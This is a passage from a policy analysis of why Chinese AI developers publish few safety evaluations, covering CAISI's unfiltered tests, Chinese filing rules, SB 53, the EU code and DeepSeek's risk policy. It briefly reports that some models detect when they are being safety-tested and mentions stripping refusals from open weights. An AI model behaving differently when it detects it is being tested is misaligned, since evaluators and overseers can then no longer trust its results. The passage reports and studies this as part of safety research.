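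CAISI tested the safeguards of the US models with their developers' filters on, but it ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Zhipu uses in its hosted service. This is a fair way to compare what a criminal can get from each model, since anyone can download GLM-5.2. The comparison doesn't show that Zhipu trains its models less carefully or that its hosted service is as permissive as the downloaded copy. The results may also understate the risk, because CAISI used only prompts and did not test a copy with its refusals removed.

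### What outside tests can replace

Once a model is public, outsiders can find out much of what its developer would report about its behaviour, for example by measuring refusals and trying jailbreaks. Their results are often more credible than the developer's. Open weights make this testing easier because testers can run the exact model people are downloading and remove its refusals to see what it would do for a determined attacker.

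Some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Fangcun gave the same warning about V4.1 Flash. Developers' own tests can have this problem too, so it isn't a reason to prefer them over outside tests.

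Outsiders cannot provide results before a model's release unless the developer gives them early access. This matters most for open-weight models because developers cannot recall downloaded copies. Zhipu, for example, could not have recalled the copies of GLM-5.2 that people downloaded before CAISI published.

Outsiders also cannot explain why a company released a model, which risks it knew about or what it changed during development. They could measure Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 81 percent themselves, but only Moonshot could report that the score would have been 90.5 percent if the company had left the cyberattack material in.

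## Why developers publish so little

Most explanations for the missing results come from outsiders, since the companies have said little about why they publish so few. Laws and standards support some of these explanations, and SemiAnalysis's figures are strong evidence against another. The rest are guesses about what the companies' managers care about.

### Results go to the regulator

Perhaps developers report their results to the government instead of publishing them. Chinese rules require testing before deployment, and Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Brian Tse of Concordia AI, covers these rules. Tse has also argued in *Time* that China is taking AI safety seriously.

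The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any general chatbot, the company must assess its safety and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Filing works roughly like this:

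1. The company tests the model, or pays someone else to, and writes a safety assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the regulator's provincial office, together with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
3. Provincial officials review the documents, may test the model themselves, and pass the case to the national office.
4. If the service passes, the regulator adds it to a public list, which gives the names of the service and the company but no test results.

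A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the assessment. It is officially a recommendation, but the Future of Life Institute calls it a de facto benchmark because regulators use it to judge whether a company has met its binding duties. Penalties for breaking China's binding rules can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service.

The standard grew out of a 2024 technical document called TC260-003, which shows what the tests involve. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Assessors must put at least 1,000 of these to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers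 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a separate set it should answer.

These are real safety evaluations, and they make it very unlikely that the major Chinese chatbots went untested, but they mainly concern content. SemiAnalysis argues that a developer can meet every Chinese rule without running a single dangerous-capability evaluation. The Future of Life Institute found that, as of June 2026, no binding national rule or recommended national standard explicitly addressed the most severe risks. A model can also pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude or biased answers but not for instructions on growing a pathogen.

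A draft standard from Shanghai comes closer. It lists biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous abilities of large models, but it requires evaluation only for cyberattacks.

The filing requirement also applies to services offered to the public. A company that only publishes model weights for download doesn't clearly offer such a service, so the rules may be weakest for open-weight releases, which can't be taken back.

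The documents therefore support part of this explanation. The regulator does have results from content tests. But filing can't explain the missing results on cyberattacks or biological weapons, because it doesn't require those tests. Filing also doesn't seem to prevent publication, since DeepSeek and Zhipu run public chatbots in China and have both published some safety results.

### No law requires publication

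California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's catastrophic risk assessments, give their results and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. The Future of Life Institute lists similar provisions in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to state-of-the-art evaluations of "systemic" risks, the EU's term for the most severe ones. They send the full report to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. In this respect the European system is closer to Chinese filing than to California's law, although it covers the severe risks that filing leaves out.

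China's nearest equivalent, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is voluntary. Version 2.0 recommended regular safety evaluations, including tests for loss of control, and warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Future of Life Institute took this as a sign that the government planned national standards on such risks. Version 3.0, issued in September 2026, was still voluntary, so a developer that publishes nothing about these risks breaks no Chinese law.

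This describes the law correctly, but it doesn't explain well how the gap arose, because the leading US laboratories began publishing before any law required it. OpenAI, for example, published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, almost three years before SB 53 took effect. Laws like SB 53 probably matter more for the future, because they make it harder for those laboratories to stop publishing.

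### Is foreign law starting to matter?

DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 seems somewhat similar to the EU code. Its four risk areas are almost the same as the four that the code requires every signatory to assess, except that the code adds radiological and nuclear risks to the chemical and biological ones. The policy's title also uses the EU phrase "systemic risk".

DeepSeek might be preparing for European enforcement, but there is a simpler domestic explanation: it could have taken both the list and the phrase "systemic risk" from Concordia AI. The policy draws on the framework by Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab, and Concordia had used the phrase in the title of its DeepSeek assessment a week earlier, though Concordia may itself have drawn on the EU code.

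EU law is much more likely than California's to cover DeepSeek's newer models, because its threshold for training compute is lower. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, while the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's, and DeepSeek's newer models are probably larger.

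Chinese law is the more likely source of DeepSeek's review committee. In April 2026 China issued measures on the ethical review of AI. The policy's term for the committee, "AI science and technology ethics committee", follows the wording of Chinese ethics rules. The committee must have at least seven members, which is also the minimum in China's 2023 general rules on ethics review.

All these links are inferences from similar wording and numbers. They also concern what DeepSeek wrote, and a company can set up an ethics committee without disclosing anything about its decisions.

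### Different customs

Another possible explanation is that US companies write their own safety policies and document them in public, while Chinese companies look to the state for instructions. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules in each domain so that they don't judge Chinese companies only by American and European habits. It also accepts that "differences in regulatory expectations" may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary commitments.

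A good argument for preferring the Chinese approach is that a company can't abandon a law as easily as a promise. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

The institute gives some credit for China's rules in its grades. It says the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect the regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. But it recommends that all three do more than follow regulations, and says leaving control of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity".

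This criticism seems right for the most severe risks. Deferring to the government works when the government has decided what companies must do. No binding Chinese rule required developers to test whether their models could help with biological weapons, so a company that waited for one would not have run the test.

Chinese researchers also know Western practice well. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a researcher responsible for training AI agents at one laboratory who took some cues on safety from METR, a US evaluation group. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that work shown at a gathering of Chinese safety researchers cited METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute as inspiration.

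So Chinese developers must know what a system card contains. Different customs could still affect what their managers think the public is entitled to see. DeepSeek's R1 paper in *Nature* fits this idea, since the company published a safety evaluation when it submitted its work to a scientific journal. But a single paper is weak evidence of how managers at Chinese developers generally think.

### Staff and money

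Thorough testing is expensive. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help with known biological and chemical weapons, it used nine experts in biology and two in chemistry, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers on one test of laboratory procedures with those of 19 people with doctorates. Chinese developers also have less computing power to spare. The Center for China Analysis's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the shortage as managed and no longer a crisis, but says laboratories are spending engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips. Those engineers might otherwise have run evaluations.

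Lack of money is probably not the main obstacle, because the richer companies published less often. SemiAnalysis found that the four large companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu) published safety evaluation results for 2 percent of their releases, while the five start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun) did so for 6.3 percent.

The large companies may release more minor variants, which would lower their percentage. But the start-ups also appear to be ahead in absolute numbers, since the percentages imply about 20 results from the start-ups and 11 from the large companies. Alibaba accounts for 7 of those 11, which leaves about 4 from the roughly 300 releases by ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu together.

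Some start-ups are no longer poor either. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, with Tencent's backing. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) describes a "billion-dollar interpretability bet" by Zhipu. A company that can spend heavily on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can surely afford to test for refusals.

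Limited resources may still explain why Chinese developers rarely publish the most demanding tests, such as those that need biologists. But they don't explain why about 95 percent of releases, by SemiAnalysis's count, had no safety score at all. Fangcun AI's quick, unaided tests of a DeepSeek model suggest that useful testing can be fairly cheap.

### Models behind the frontier

A developer whose models trail the best ones might reasonably test less. If a criminal can already get more help from an American model, a weaker Chinese one adds little danger. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, says Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, and CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The tiers in DeepSeek's policy rest on similar reasoning.

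But the US laboratories were already worried about their own models eight or nine months ago. OpenAI rated GPT-5 "High" for biology and chemistry in August 2025, before it released GPT-5.2, which GLM-5.2 roughly matched overall. Similar overall ability doesn't prove similar ability in biology, but it is a good reason to test for it, and GLM-5.2 was due for that test by OpenAI's standard.

A weaker model without filters may also be more useful to an attacker than a stronger American one with them.

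The lag is also smaller in some areas than in others. Security researchers found GLM-5.2 on par with Anthropic's Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. On the CyberGym benchmark, Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 43.2 percent early in 2026, about half of what GLM-5.3 scored that August. The jump overstates Zhipu's general progress because GLM-5.3 had special training, but it shows how quickly an argument based on being behind can become outdated in cybersecurity, where the danger is.

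Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) calls China's progress towards frontier models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. Publishing dangerous-capability evaluations would reduce that uncertainty. A developer that says its model is too weak to need testing is making a claim that only tests can establish.

### Leaving the tests to others

DeepSeek says that releasing weights lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves, according to ChinaTechNews. This is true, and it is an advantage over closed models. Releasing weights could also make a developer feel less responsible for publishing its own tests, because outsiders will probably test the model themselves.

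Leaving safety tests to outsiders after release is too late for a dangerous model, because the developer can't recall the weights, though it would be reasonable for a harmless one. DeepSeek's policy now requires tests before release, so the company evidently doesn't think later testing by outsiders is enough.

Any claim that this reasoning led a developer to skip a test or withhold a result is conjecture. DeepSeek has cited inspection by outsiders as a reason to release open weights, which is different from using it to excuse missing system cards.

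### Competition

Testing takes time, and a developer that delays a release may lose customers to a rival. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, described the pressure in a September 2026 blog post, writing that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He expected that within a year AI would write low-level code as well as he did, and thought that other companies' models would end his career even if he slowed DeepSeek down.

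Liu was writing about his job, not safety tests, and he doesn't speak for DeepSeek's management. His post is good evidence that people at the company feel they are in a race, but weak evidence that the race is why it left out safety results.

Competition also can't explain the gap on its own, because US laboratories face it too. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the start of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to work on safeguards. Both companies had at least as much to lose from a delay as their Chinese rivals. Publishing existing test results takes much less time than either measure.

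A better explanation may be that customers don't demand safety evaluations. ChinaTechNews reports that GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, which offers more than 400. Zhipu had released it without a full system card, but users evidently didn't insist on one when a model was cheap and performed well. If customers don't mind the omission, a company has little commercial reason to publish an unflattering score.

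### Low priority

The harshest explanation is that Chinese developers don't care much about the most severe risks. Their leaders have given mixed signals. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, rarely speaks in public, and his best-known interview, from July 2024, is mainly about research, prices and open source. DeepSeek may still test for these risks in private. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed a statement in Beijing in March 2024 that called for red lines on AI systems that copy themselves, deceive people or help to make weapons. Yet Zhipu has published fewer results on these risks than his signature might suggest.

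The Chinese government has also given mixed signals. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow frontier development as "fearmongering", while state media called them a "Cold War playbook". During a visit to Washington that month, Xi Jinping said that AI must stay under human control. A Chinese developer could conclude that Beijing cares about safety but suspects that warnings about catastrophe are an American tactic. Publishing a system card full of tests for catastrophic risks might then seem politically awkward, though no developer is known to have held one back for this reason.

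SemiAnalysis looked for attitudes of this kind in 102 texts by Chinese experts and officials. Such texts can show how people around the industry think about severe risks, but they are only indirect evidence of why a particular company left safety out of a technical report. The most useful evidence would be the companies' internal decisions about what to test and publish, which they don't disclose.
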